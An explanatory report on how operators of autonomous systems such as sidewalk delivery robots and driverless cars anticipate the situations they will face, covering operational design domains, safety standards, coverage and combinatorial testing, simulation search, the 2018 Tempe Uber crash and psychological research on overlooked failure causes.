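# How well operators anticipate the situations an autonomous system will face

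## What an operator has to anticipate, and what counts as a gap

An autonomous system is a combination of machines, software and people that can act with little or no human supervision. The term covers driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and underwater vehicles, as well as parts of larger machines, such as an aircraft's autopilot. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, point out that when such a system replaces a human, nobody can count on a suitably qualified person to respond safely to something unusual. Someone therefore has to make some of that person's judgements before the system sets out.

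The operator is the organisation or person who decides where, when and how to use the system, and who therefore has to anticipate the situations it will face. A supervisor watches the system while it runs or answers its requests for help. Before deployment, every operator forms some picture of the situations the system will meet and how it will behave in them, which this report calls the operator's advance model. Some of the model is written in formal documents and some is known only to the people who planned the service, which is one reason it is hard to see what the model leaves out.

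### A delivery robot's advance model

A company that delivers takeaway meals with small wheeled robots on city pavements has to begin its advance model with the surroundings. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) lists pedestrian traffic, terrain, road conditions, obstacles and weather among the things that affect how efficiently these robots travel. A company that also cares about safety would add the light, the height of kerbs and the places where the mobile signal drops out. The model then has to cover events, such as a child running across the robot's path, a car reversing out of a driveway, or a scooter left lying across the pavement. For each event the company expects some behaviour from the robot, such as slowing, steering round, waiting, or stopping to call a supervisor. It also assumes things about other people, for instance that pedestrians will step aside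 and that a supervisor will answer within a few seconds.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions (place, weather, traffic, time and so on) in which engineers mean the system to work. For the robot, it might be a specific set of forty streets between eight in the morning and ten at night, with no snow and no kerb above eight centimetres. A scenario is a description of events that the system may have to handle, and Hodge and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the events in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range and a distribution, so the pedestrian might walk at anything from 0.5 to 3 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so the pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and the van is two metres from the robot.

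A one-sentence description of a situation covers a very large number of concrete cases. For example, ten quantities with five possible settings each give 9,765,625 combinations. Hodge and colleagues consider it infeasible to write out a comprehensive set of the rare, concrete cases by hand. They add that the operational design domain may itself miss scenarios, and that designers sometimes have only partial knowledge, or none, of the environment where the system will operate.

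Coverage is the share of the situations met in use that the advance model includes. It can be counted by type or by frequency, and the two results can differ widely. Suppose the company's robots meet 10,000 situations in a month, which sort into 200 types, and the company had listed 120 of those types. If the listed types account for 9,900 of the encounters, coverage is 60% by type and 99% by frequency. The robots were therefore almost always in situations the planners had anticipated, even though the planners had missed 40% of the types. When many rare types together make up a large share of encounters, which is called a heavy tail, failing to list them lowers coverage by frequency too.

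Both figures depend on how finely the company describes things. "Obstacle on the pavement" covers bins, wheelchairs and sheets of glass, and leaves open whether the robot can detect glass. The denominator is everything the robot meets in use, so it does not exist before deployment. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes, as future work, labelling a vehicle fleet's driving logs by behaviour (from a list of 21) and by operating conditions, and computing a coverage score from the labels. The score would show how much of the list the fleet has exercised, but not whether the list omits a behaviour. According to the University of York, arguing that tests have covered the operational design domain is still one of the challenges in testing highly automated driving.

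### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers that vehicles cause when nothing in them has broken. (A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts.) ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether anybody has identified them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. This gives four areas, which also apply to other autonomous systems and are filled in here for the delivery robot.

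| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian with a pram blocks the way, and the robot waits | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera at one crossing, and the engineers have yet to fix it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a fallen kite lies across the pavement, which nobody had thought of, and the robot stops in front of it | Area 3: a situation nobody has thought of, in which the robot does something dangerous |

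*Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) describes the aim as enlarging area 1 and shrinking areas 2 and 3. An operator can shrink area 3, the unknown unsafe scenarios, in several ways. Analysis, simulation or bad experience may reveal a scenario, which moves it into area 2, and a repair then moves it into area 1. Narrowing the operational design domain, for example by keeping robots off streets with roadworks, removes some scenarios without anyone having to identify them. A general improvement, such as making a robot stop for any solid object, makes some scenarios safe even if nobody ever identifies them.

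Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3 directly, because a scenario leaves the area once someone identifies it. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires a manufacturer to evaluate the hazardous scenarios it has identified, show that the remaining risk from unknown ones meets a stated criterion, and keep monitoring vehicles in the field. Madala and Do explain that the standards concentrate on showing that unknowns are rare and on collecting them as they occur, because identifying every unknown is impossible.

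### Unknown to whom?

Madala and Do argue that the usual reading of "unknown" in this scheme, as unknown to the engineers, is too narrow. They say engineers should also ask what is unknown to the vehicle as a whole and to each of its learned components, which are programs that got their behaviour from training examples. Here, an object is "unknown" to a component if the component cannot detect or identify it.

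A program trained only on traffic signs cannot detect pedestrians, but the vehicle can still detect them if another program on board does. A vehicle can also ignore a correct reading from one of its own sensors, as when the laser scanner picks up a pedestrian whom the cameras miss and the software gives the cameras priority. The engineers themselves may never have considered a pedestrian in a reflective costume, and so have no plan for one. Or a detector may recognise a pedestrian in one video frame and lose the same pedestrian in the next, in which case the engineers know about pedestrians but not about the lapse or its cause.

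The mismatch can also help, because learned components generalise to some extent and a robot may deal correctly with an object that appears neither in its training data nor on the engineers' list. Madala and Do write that the vehicle's unknowns would match the engineers' if the software were robust and free of random variation, but with today's learned components they do not. Their argument rests on a constructed example, not fleet data, so it shows that the lists can differ but not how often they do. If the delivery company adds "wheelchair user" to its list, the robot's vision software may still not recognise every kind of wheelchair.

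### Four kinds of gap

A coverage gap is a situation, variant, combination or scale of event that occurs in operation but that the advance model left out or got wrong. A surprise is an event in operation that reveals such a gap.

The most obvious gap is a situation nobody listed. For example, a robot might drive into freshly poured concrete because it looks like flat, empty pavement to the robot's sensors. Some street features exist only in a few places, as Madala and Do note, and a team from elsewhere may never have heard of them. Other features appear after the team has finished its list.

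A gap can also exist within a situation the company did list. For example, a list might include "walls and street furniture" when everyone who wrote it was thinking of opaque surfaces. In Chicago, a Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter, according to CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*. Glass is the kind of variant that people can overlook when they write a general entry. The crash may have had a different cause, though. Serve said it was still investigating, and a brake failure would be a defect rather than a gap in anticipation.

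Combinations are harder to list, because every item may be familiar on its own. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that creates a hazard only if other obstacles stand in particular places. Scale has a similar effect. In ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the robot company Coco said an error had made several of its robots reroute at the same time as they left their station in the morning. One robot changing its route is routine, but several doing so together blocked the pavement. The vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman told Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, that stopping properly at one dead traffic light is the least anyone should expect of a driverless taxi, and that the harder question is what happens when all the lights go out. If 98% of vehicles cope, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20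 in trouble at the same moment. Vehicles that share software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make theirs more or less independently.

The remaining kind of gap appears when the system changes but the list does not. Last spring the robot recognised people on crutches. Over the summer the company retrained the vision software to deal better with rain, and the new version misses some of them. The list still marks that situation as handled, which is no longer true. A similar gap proved costly on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. The flight software still contained code from the older Ariane 4 that the new rocket did not need in that phase of flight. The code crashed the main computer, and the backup had failed moments earlier for the same reason. Rechecking the existing entries after each change helps against this kind of gap, but lengthening the list does not.

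### Foreseen is one thing, handled well is another

The rows of the ISO grid show whether somebody foresaw a situation, and the columns show whether the system copes with it. Discussions of failures often confuse the two. If a robot hits a bin because its wheel motor jams, it has handled a foreseen situation badly, and the remedy is a better motor. Nobody foresaw the fallen kite, but a robot that stops safely in front of it has handled the situation well. The kite still counts as a surprise, and it is useful because it reveals a gap without causing harm, but an operator who investigates only accidents will miss it.

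People can sometimes disagree about whether the operator foresaw an event. Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona* describes a delivery robot in Arizona that encountered an armed police operation. Officers told it to leave, but it stayed until the operation ended, and they had to adapt their plan for entering a house. The robot's owners replied that it had behaved as intended, by stopping and waiting safely. They are right if the situation is described as a blocked path, which the operator had planned for, but stopping and waiting was the wrong response to a police officer's order to leave. In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015), David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, calls such machines literal-minded because they do what is right for their model of the world even when the actual world is different. He assigns the job of noticing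 the difference to people.

### Doyle's catch

Much of what an operator believes about a system comes from demonstrations. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) warned that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". In 2016, Woods called this Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. According to the encyclopedia entry *Doyle's catch*, Woods added that the real world is typically far from ideal, so a system needs enough robustness to close the gap between the demonstration and the real thing.

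Alderson and Doyle hold that making a system work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working when scale, interactions, surroundings and components all vary. A demonstration can succeed with that small fraction alone. They define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a specified set of disturbances. The claim "our robot is robust" is therefore incomplete until it names the property and the disturbances, as in "our robot stays upright on wet kerbs of up to eight centimetres", which a buyer can check. A demonstration supports claims about the disturbances that occurred in it. The people who staged it chose those disturbances from their own advance model, so whatever the model leaves out is likely to be missing from the demonstration too.

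Simulation has the same weakness. *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (2023) observes that simulations draw on what people already know and lack some of the surprises of the real world. A simulator can still combine familiar elements in ways nobody had considered, and Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even crude simulations exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. But it will not produce an element that nobody has put into it, such as wet concrete.

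Woods argues in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that autonomous systems tend to be brittle, meaning that their performance collapses suddenly when events challenge their boundaries. A demonstration that stays within those boundaries may therefore look flawless however close it comes to them, whereas a gradual decline in performance would give some warning.

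Doyle's catch does not show that a system which performed well in a demonstration will fail in use, and it does not measure the gap between the two. Alderson and Doyle argue from engineering theory and from cases such as Ariane 5, and their subject is complex networks in general. The catch also does not count against evidence from ordinary use, where the operator no longer picks the conditions. Serve says that its robots have made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident. A record like that is much stronger evidence than a staged run, but the count is the company's own. The organiser of a petition against delivery robots in Chicago told CBS News that people had reported hundreds of incidents through it, so a good deal depends on what each side calls an incident. Any such record also covers only the streets, seasons and software versions in which the robots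 have operated.

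## Describing the operating conditions and building the list of scenarios

An operator's engineers usually begin by describing the conditions of use, called the operational design domain. They derive scenarios from it, first in words and then with exact numbers, and later add scenarios from recorded trips and simulation. Each step draws mostly on the one before, so an early omission tends to persist.

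### Choosing attributes and setting limits

An attribute is a property of the surroundings that the operator chooses to record, such as rainfall, kerb height or the presence of cyclists. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), still in its first edition, catalogues attributes for vehicles that drive themselves under stated conditions. The catalogue has three main branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, including lanes, road surfaces, junctions, signs and roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself.

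Even limited agreement on how to describe an operating domain is recent. *Setting AI in context* (2022) cites proposals that ranged from plain lists of items to a detailed classification of road structures, and one that counted the system's internal capabilities as part of the domain. According to the same case study, the usual definition did not specify what belongs in a domain or how to argue that a description is complete. ISO 34503 supplies a common vocabulary, but ISO writes that in practice no definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place where the vehicle works.

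ISO calls the real conditions in that place the target operational domain. The delivery robot's design might exclude kerbs above eight centimetres, while two corners on its forty streets have kerbs of ten. ISO recommends comparing the design domain, before deployment, with the needs of the people who will use or regulate the service. Where the place contains conditions outside the design domain, the developer needs an objectively defined boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it. A rain gauge reading is a better boundary than "no heavy rain" because two people can disagree about whether a shower is heavy.

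Many of the domain's limits come from known weaknesses of the machine. Guidance from the University of York gives the example of cameras that work badly in bright, low sun, in which case the domain has to specify lighting conditions. It also has to cover wet or icy surfaces, because they lengthen stopping distances. This method works only for weaknesses that the engineers already know about.

The resulting list of limits can be very short. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the limits Uber had set. The cars had to stay within a mapped area, off highways and at or below 45 miles per hour. Uber excluded heavy rain, snowfall and accumulated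 snow, but set no limit on light and no conditions about what other people might do.

### What a map boundary and a weather limit leave out

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) offers a checklist for describing operating conditions. Official guidance in the United States at the time named road types, geography, speed and weather, followed by "other domain constraints", and the paper tries to specify what those other constraints are. Koopman and Fratrik drew the checklist from experience with a variety of autonomous vehicle projects, and they expect many of the entries to apply to other autonomous systems.

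| The limit as written | Entries in the checklist that it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Within five kilometres of the city centre" | Slope, camber and surface of each street; lanes that change direction by time of day; whether the map shows this week's roadworks; gaps in radio coverage; local habits of signalling and giving way |
| "No snow or heavy rain" | Glare, ice, wind and dust; electromagnetic interference; potholes full of water; mud, salt spray or smashed insects on a sensor |

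Koopman's blog post *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* uses Canton Avenue in Pittsburgh to illustrate the problem with defining operating conditions by an area on a map. The street is less than four miles from the city centre, partly cobbled, and so steep that cars slide down it in winter, sometimes backwards. A circle drawn on a map would include it without showing its slope or surface.

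The checklist covers much more than the surroundings. Its objects and people include street dining, funeral processions, farm animals, civilians directing traffic, and the chairs some residents use to reserve parking spaces. It also includes things that a sensor may mistake for obstacles, such as a bouncing drink can or a steel bridge joint. Koopman and Fratrik count cleaning, repair and relocation to another city as manoeuvres, along with turns and lane changes. The checklist also covers faults, from worn tyres to outdated maps.

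They then treat these four parts (domain, objects and events, manoeuvres, faults) as the axes of one space. For every combination, the developer should either declare it out of bounds or make sure the vehicle handles it. Dismissing a combination as unlikely is risky for a large fleet. If something happens once in 100,000 trips and the fleet makes 20,000 trips a day, some vehicle will encounter it about every five days.

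Koopman and Fratrik call their list "almost certainly incomplete", and they did not measure how many real surprises it would have prevented. The list is mainly meant to keep a team from overlooking a factor that someone else already knows matters. The blog post reprinted only the part on surroundings, with a request for missing factors, and a reader proposed malicious exploitation. The full paper mentions attacks under faults, so even a reader with a good list can miss an entry under another heading.

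A similar approach appears in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. The current third edition added self-driving lorries to its scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The developer has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard includes long lists of prompts on what to consider, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes as a way to encourage thought about exceptional aspects of the domain.

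The scope text of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), reproduced by GlobalSpec, gives the example of a car that has to be the first to park in an open farm field with no markings or attendants, and with cows and hay bales scattered about. If the operator's domain includes such a field, the safety case has to address it. The text describes its prompt lists as non-exhaustive, so teams are expected to add to them, and it calls the requirements necessary but "possibly not sufficient". Who checks the additions therefore matters a great deal. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that conformance requires a self-audit and an independent assessment, and that the independent assessor may be a company employee.

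### From conditions to scenarios

A scenario adds events to the conditions described in a domain. ISO derives scenarios roughly as follows. Engineers pick a set of conditions from the domain, such as a narrow pavement after dark in light rain. They choose what the robot should do there from a library of behaviours, such as "pass a parked vehicle". Then they specify what everyone else does and what triggers it, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van when the robot is four metres away.

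The result is a functional scenario. ISO next requests an abstract version, which describes the same events formally enough for a computer to process, followed by logical and concrete versions. Teams can find scenarios they would not find from the conditions alone by using hazard analysis methods such as HAZOP, in which they apply set guide words like "late" or "reverse" to each function.

ISO calls for tests inside the domain, at its boundary and outside it. The tests outside the domain check that nobody can use the system there. ISO also requires comparing the test scenarios with the written domain to analyse how much of it they cover. Like the proposed coverage score for driving logs, this comparison can reveal gaps in the tests, such as a lack of tests on wet cobbles, but not gaps in the written domain.

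### Covering the combinations

Suppose the delivery company settles on ten attributes, including light, surface, kerb height and pedestrian behaviour, and allows four values for each. That gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute of simulation each, a single computer would need about two years to run them all. An eleventh attribute would raise that to about eight years, and a change to the software could mean starting again.

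Testing every pair of values takes far fewer tests. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair of attributes can take 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 pairs of values. A single test includes 45 of them. At least 16 tests are needed to include them all, since any two attributes have 16 combinations and each test includes only one, but the company can do it with about 30 well-chosen tests instead of a million.

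Three attributes with two values each give eight combinations. Pairwise testing can cover every pair of values from different attributes in four tests, but it leaves the other four combinations untested.

| Test | Light | Surface | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Stands still |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Crosses |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Crosses |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Stands still |

The four tests include night with a wet surface, night with a crossing pedestrian, and a wet surface with a crossing pedestrian, but no test combines all three. A robot that fails only when a pedestrian crosses a wet surface at night would therefore pass all four. In the larger case, the ten attributes have 7,680 three-way combinations of values. Thirty tests can include at most 3,600 of them, so more than half go untested.

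How much this matters depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this in software between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, and all or nearly all failures involved no more than six. NIST therefore considers pairwise testing insufficient and recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations, which in several studies found every fault that exhaustive testing found. For the ten attributes, six-way coverage takes at least 4^6 = 4,096 tests, which is far more than the 30 for pairwise coverage but a small fraction of the million possible combinations.

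It is not clear how well NIST's finding applies to a robot on a pavement. The original studies predate the learned vision components that such robots now use, and these components may fail because of a combination of many small image features. Representing a continuous quantity by four values also leaves gaps. A robot that handles pedestrians walking at 1.3 and 2.1 metres per second could still misjudge one walking at 1.7. The most serious limitation is that covering every combination of ten listed attributes does not account for attributes missing from the list.

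In practice, developers may not even reach the level that NIST recommends. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that developers of driverless cars mostly measure coverage for one, two or three factors at a time.

### Additions from recorded operation

Recordings can add situations to the list that nobody thought of in advance. The simplest method is to have people mark these situations as they happen. In Uber's test cars, the supervisor could use a tablet to tag an outside event of interest or an odd action by the car, which took one or two touches while the car was moving. This works only if the supervisor notices the event and has a hand free.

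Mühlenstädt and Bause automate part of the work. Their program turns each moment of recorded traffic into a graph, in which each road user is a point and the lines between points show who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. It then searches these graphs for small predefined patterns, called archetypes, such as one car following another with a third alongside. The share of road users who fit some archetype measures coverage, and those who fit none are worth examining. A second method trains a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that unusual scenes end up far from the rest and no one has to define patterns for them. The program ran on real and simulated traffic.

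Both methods can find unusual arrangements of traffic, but only in terms of the features recorded in the graph. In the published version, these are mainly lanes, positions, speeds and types of road user. The program therefore treats two scenes with the same cars in the same places as alike, even if smoke is drifting across one of them. Users can add attributes such as smoke to the graph, but they have to think of them first.

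### Simulation search

A simulator lets engineers run dangerous events many times without putting anyone at risk. The basic method is to draw values at random from the ranges in a logical scenario. For the pedestrian behind the van, the program might vary walking speed, the distance to the van and when the pedestrian steps out, and record each collision. Most random draws produce uneventful runs, so researchers often use optimisation instead.

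A genetic algorithm is one common form of search. The program runs, say, 50 random versions of the scenario and scores each by how close the robot came to the pedestrian. It keeps the ten with the smallest distances, mixes their values, makes small random changes, and runs the new versions. After many rounds, the scenarios concentrate around those in which the robot hits or nearly hits the pedestrian. This search can find a narrow range of speeds and timings that a fixed grid of values would miss.

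*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies on testing "end-to-end" driving systems, in which a learned program goes from sensor readings to driving with few separate stages in between. Eight of the studies used this kind of search. Three of these varied the traffic scene and environment in general, and five varied how vehicles behave or interact. The searches started from a set of parameters, a formal description of scenarios, or recorded traffic. In each case, the optimiser could change only what somebody had decided it could change.

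*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) describes a small experiment comparing several kinds of simulated pedestrian, from ones that move at random to ones that plan their path to come close to the car. The whole test world was a straight two-lane road, 99 metres long, with a pavement on each side, so the car could never meet a bend or a hill, however cleverly the pedestrians behaved. With few pedestrians, the cleverer ones produced useful tests sooner, but because each test ended at that point, they went through fewer different situations than the random ones. A search that is good at finding one kind of failure may therefore reveal less about the rest of the space.

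Programs that learn to generate traffic from recordings loosen the restriction somewhat, because they can produce arrangements that nobody wrote a parameter for. Two of the 17 studies used such programs. The recordings then limit the output instead of the parameter list, so an event missing from the recordings is unlikely to be generated.

Search also does not determine when to stop. Statistical rules can partly address this by using the rate of new finds to estimate what remains. Industry clearly wants more help with this. Song and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at a car manufacturer, and half of the 12 questions they raised concerned completeness, such as how to handle an infinite number of scenarios or how much coverage is enough. Of the 17 studies in the review, 16 were about generating critical scenarios and one addressed completeness. This imbalance applies only to end-to-end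 systems, and the rapid review did not aim to find every study, so the figures probably do not represent the whole field.

### The written domain and the domain the software responds to

All of this work uses categories that make sense to people, such as rain, night or pedestrian. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) argues that this is a mistake when a learned component handles perception. A motor has a temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. A human driver understands "fog" much as the engineer who wrote the word does. A neural network, however, receives arrays of numbers, and the boundary between inputs it handles well and inputs it handles badly need not follow any human category. The paper's example is an object detector that labelled street art on the side of a building as a bus, and most people would not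 think to list murals as a difficult condition.

Ryan and McDermid conclude that refining the written domain, testing more rare cases and adding training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may create false confidence. They would instead examine the trained component to find out where it works. Engineers could then use other parts of the system to protect against the gaps, and retrain only when a gap is severe and they have no better remedy. The operator should also monitor for conditions outside those where the component works, without assuming that fog or rain causes problems for the software just because it does for people.

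The case for a mismatch is persuasive and fits Madala and Do's point that a component's unknowns differ from the engineers' unknowns. The case for the remedy is much weaker, because Ryan and McDermid report no experiment and say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal boundaries into terms a safety engineer can use, and might have to repeat the work after each retraining. An operator would still need a domain written in human terms, because decisions about where and when to send a robot concern streets and hours.

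### The Tempe crash

Ryan and McDermid cite the mismatch as a contributor to the death in Tempe. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The road was urban, dry and lit, and the car was travelling at no more than 45 miles per hour, which put it within every limit Uber had set.

The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software predicted an object's path partly from a goal it assigned based on the object's type. It normally gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane, for example, but it gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and in this case it never classified the person as one.

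The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the software repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, discarding her earlier positions each time. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and predicted that each would either stay still or travel along the next lane. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second as a deliberate precaution against false alarms.

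The omission in the design only partly explains the collision, because Uber relied on the supervisor in the driving seat to handle such emergencies. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It judged that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the collision.

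People at Uber had foreseen the situation. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, supervisors had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and its training prepared supervisors for jaywalkers. But the software had no goal to assign to such a pedestrian, and Uber misjudged both how the car would behave and how reliably a supervisor would make up for it. A longer checklist such as Koopman and Fratrik's, which lists crossing between junctions as a common way people break the rules, might have prompted someone to connect the known situation with the gap in the software.

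The unstable labels are closer to what Ryan and McDermid have in mind. "Pedestrian" was already one of the software's categories, and adding "pedestrian with bicycle" to a document would not by itself have stabilized the classification. Uber later changed both parts of the design. The software can now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, which deals with one situation. It also keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, which should help with any object it classifies unreliably, whether or not anyone has listed it.

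## What people leave out when they try to foresee failures

Checklists, standards and simulation searches all depend on somebody noticing that an entry is missing. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people do this unaided. People tend to overlook even large omissions, and they are usually overconfident in their estimates.

### The car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start. Its six main branches were the battery, starting, fuel and ignition systems, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems".

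College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch of a fault tree, a diagram that groups the possible causes. Some students saw the whole tree, while others saw a version without three of the main branches. All of them read that the categories probably did not cover everything. Students who noticed the missing branches should have moved those branches' share of the delays to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average estimates.

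| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other" in the full tree | What it should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of delays to starting, ignition and mischief. Among students who saw a tree without those branches, the share assigned to "all other problems" was only about six percentage points higher. The rest of the 39 points went to the remaining branches, with the battery's share rising from 26% to 43%.

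The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students given the same tree. They still overlooked more than half of what was missing from a subject they worked on every day. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but these figures suggest a larger difference. The size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain because only 29 took part, in two groups.

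The "should have become" column comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, and nobody checked those estimates against breakdown records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on what is in front of them, but not which estimates were right. That dependence is still a problem for an operator. If the delivery company lists eleven hazards and gives "anything else" 5%, it can learn very little from the 5% about how much the list leaves out.

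A shorter list can also make the whole activity look safer. In a second study, people who saw a shortened fault tree thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split in two, so a hazard list with five entries for pedestrians and one for weather may lead a team to give pedestrians more weight before anyone has looked at data.

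### Why the missing causes stay out of mind

In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same error in managers and reduced it by asking them to generate further causes. This fits an explanation based on availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who read "ignition" think of spark plugs, but "all other problems" makes them think of nothing in particular.

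Another possible explanation is that some causes fit under several headings. In the car tree, for example, cold weather appears as a reason for both a weak battery and thick engine oil. Someone shown the tree without its engine branch might sensibly count cold weather under the battery. People may also find the tree credible and assume that whoever drew it included everything important.

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these explanations separately in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied the credibility of the story behind the tree, watched people generate causes, and watched other people sort causes into categories. They concluded that availability broadly threatens estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity worsens the problem. They could not trace any of the error to credibility.

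If people had overlooked missing causes because they trusted the list (credibility), a note saying "this list may be incomplete" might have fixed the problem, but the students in the original experiment read such a note and it did not help much. When the missing causes don't come to mind (availability), somebody has to point them out. When it is unclear which category a cause belongs to (ambiguity), sharper definitions resolve this, such as a rule about whether a robot that slips on wet leaves counts under "weather" or "surface".

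However, asking people to think of more causes can lead them to give less weight to the causes they haven't listed. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who generated more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. Producing a long list felt difficult, and people who knew relatively little about the subject took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. Those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. A new employee who struggles to name ten more hazards may therefore conclude that the list is nearly complete. The study also found that knowledgeable people made a smaller error than others but still made one, which agrees with the mechanics' figures.

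### Thinking of causes from scratch

The people in the fault-tree experiments started from a diagram somebody else had drawn, but an operator often has to start without one. Psychologists use the term "hypothesis generation" for thinking up possible explanations for an observation, and *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making* lists medicine, auditing and fault detection in nuclear power plants among the work that relies on it. Charles Gettys and colleagues, who began publishing experiments on it in the late 1970s, found that people produce only a few of the possible hypotheses. Anticipating failures is probably harder, because a doctor has the patient's symptoms as a prompt, while an operator planning a service has no failure to explain yet.

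People get many of their ideas about possible failures from experience, which also limits what they imagine. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study by Robert Kates of people who lived and worked on flood plains. Kates found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought they should worry about, and that people had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred. Similarly, a delivery company that has never had more than three robots stranded in one morning could easily plan for four without considering that forty might be stranded.

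Slovic and colleagues also collected examples of what experts had overlooked. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, electrical cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core. At Three Mile Island, operators with inadequate training and a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed what the reactor was doing. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but people felt safe and built on the flood plain, so average yearly losses rose.

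Most of these failures involved either a connection between parts or people's reactions to the system, which have no obvious place in a list organised by component. Delivery robots could plausibly change people's behaviour, as the levees did. Once pedestrians learn that the robots always stop, some may start walking out in front of them. The examples come from known disasters and accidents, so they give an idea of what experts miss but not how often they miss it.

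### Ranges that are too narrow

An operator also has to estimate how often the situations it has thought of will occur. A careful forecaster gives a range, such as "I am 98% sure that the robots will need help between 5 and 20 times per 1,000 trips". If the forecaster's confidence is justified, about 2% of such ranges will miss the true value. Slovic and colleagues report that in experiments with many kinds of people and questions, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside the ranges. Psychologists now call this tendency to give ranges that are too narrow "overprecision".

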